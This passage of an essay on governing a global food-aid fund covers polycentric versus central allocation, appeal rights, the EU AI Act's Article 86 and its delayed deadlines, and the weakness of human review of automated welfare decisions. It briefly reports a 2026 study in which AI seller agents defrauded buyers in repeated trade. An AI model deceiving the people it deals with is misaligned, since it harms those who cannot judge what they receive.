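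Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found that after a bad harvest, Indian state governments distributed more public food where more people read newspapers. This supports Sen's explanation, although states with more readers may differ in other ways. Critics cite severe hunger in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, both of which held elections. Whether these cases contradict Sen depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. Sen stressed that elections work much less well against ordinary malnutrition, which causes less visible deaths and gets little news coverage. India, for example, has avoided famine since independence but still has millions of undernourished children.

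Sen's finding poses a problem for a global fund because the protection he describes depends on voters. A minister in Delhi can lose her seat over a famine in her state, but people in a camp in Sudan cannot vote out the fund's directors or the governments that finance it. Journalists could still expose a failure, but their readers may not care much about it.

### One system or many

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation. She found that many succeeded through several centres of authority with overlapping powers, an arrangement called polycentric governance. Local groups set and monitor their own rules, and larger bodies settle disputes between them. An aid system of this kind would have several agencies in each region, all following some common standards.

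Overlap between agencies protects people from mistakes. If 1,000 people qualify and a single system misses 20 per cent of them, 200 go without help. If three agencies each miss 20 per cent independently, only eight people would be missed by all three. This protection disappears if all three rely on the same phone records and so miss the same people, as with repeated refusals by a shared model.

Separate agencies that do not coordinate may duplicate each other's work. They may feed one family three times, which is a serious waste when there is too little food. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that a central hub needs one link to each local unit, while units that coordinate directly each need a link to every other. For 30 agencies, that is 30 links compared with 870, counting each direction separately.

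Dividing the work among AI agents does not guarantee a good result either. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic does. Without legal liability, one-off trade between AI agents broke down. In repeated trade, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers looked mostly at the price. Like these buyers, most aid recipients cannot easily judge whether a treatment is the one they need.

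It makes sense to divide the work between a world body and local agencies. A world body is better placed to measure hunger on one scale and move money between continents, because no local agency can compare Sudan with Malawi. Local agencies are better placed to choose how to meet needs and to deliver the help, because both depend on local knowledge. A useful safeguard would be to ensure that no organisation, including the world body, is ever the only source of food in a place. That would cost more than a monopoly, and in the most dangerous places only one agency may be willing to go.

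### Reasons, appeals and someone who can overturn the decision

Even a well-designed system will refuse some people it should have helped. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked how health insurers could limit treatment fairly when people disagree about the right principles. Their answer, which they called accountability for reasonableness, sets four conditions:

1. The decision and the reasons for it are public.
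2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs under scarcity.
3. People can appeal, and the allocator revises its decisions in the light of new evidence.
4. Somebody enforces the first three conditions.

If the fund refused a clinic in Somalia, it would have to publish its grounds, such as the cost per patient, and reconsider if the district showed that the fund had used the wrong population figure. The fund therefore could not keep its formula secret, even though Colombia's experience shows that people manipulate a formula they know. It could publish the criteria and their weights but rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as a child's measured weight.

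Critics object that fair-minded people may accept both sides' reasons and still disagree, so the conditions cannot select between food and schooling. Daniels and Sabin intended this, because they wanted decisions that the losers could regard as legitimate. The fourth condition, enforcement, is a harder problem for a global fund. A national regulator or court can enforce the rules on an insurer, but a sole world allocator would have nobody above it. An independent tribunal could enforce them only if the fund could not dismiss the tribunal's members or cut its budget.

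The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into law. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used by public authorities, or on their behalf, to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively and override them. *Article 86* of the Act lets anyone harmed by a decision based on such a system demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation does not reverse the decision, so a rejected applicant still needs an appeal under national law.

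These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then must comply only if they are substantially modified, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore use an older system for nearly four more years before the duties apply to it.

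The rule is also narrow. The European Commission says it does not cover a system that only suggests support services to people and fills in their forms, because such a system does not judge whether they qualify. Nowak notes that it covers a charity working on its own caseload only when the charity acts for a public authority. The Act governs systems sold or used in the EU, so it would do little for a family refused food in Sudan.

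The UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, Philip Alston, warned the General Assembly in October 2019 that governments risked stumbling "zombie-like" into a digital welfare dystopia. He argued that they were using automation to cut spending and to watch and punish claimants, when they could have used it to raise living standards. He also supported a lawsuit against a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud. A court in The Hague stopped its use in 2020, partly because nobody could check how it worked. In 2021 the UN's human rights chief called for a halt to AI systems that seriously threatened human rights until safeguards were in place. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI in 2024 and set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but none of these steps gives a person refused aid anyone to appeal to.

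Both the EU's rule and most aid agencies' policies rely on a human reviewer, but the evidence suggests that people do this job poorly. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants using a computer's risk score. The participants did worse on average than the score alone and were poor at judging when it was wrong. Green later examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, and that having a human reviewer can make a faulty system look safe.

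From 2013 to 2015, the computer system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A later state review found that about 85 per cent of the accusations the computer had made alone were wrong. Staff involvement helped, but 44 per cent of the accusations in which staff had taken some part were still wrong.

Reviewers need time and real power to disagree. If a fund refused 100,000 people, reviewing each case for ten minutes would take about ten full-time reviewers a year. The fund could test them by adding cases with known errors to their queue. If 5,000 of the refusals were wrong and reviewers caught 30 per cent of the planted errors, about 3,500 people would probably still be wrongly denied help. The fund should also visit a random sample of the people it refused or never registered, because those who have no phone or cannot read are the least likely to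 appeal.

Individual appeals cannot correct a bad rule. If the fund measures success by the number of people it reaches, it may follow its rule correctly in every case and still give each person too little to live on. Edelman and colleagues describe how institutions replace what people care about with such measures, and point out that democratic correction takes years or decades while technology changes much faster. A fund could shorten the delay by having each rule expire on a set date unless a body that includes recipients renews it. It would need a fallback, such as continuing everyone's existing rations, so that people still receive food if the body cannot agree.
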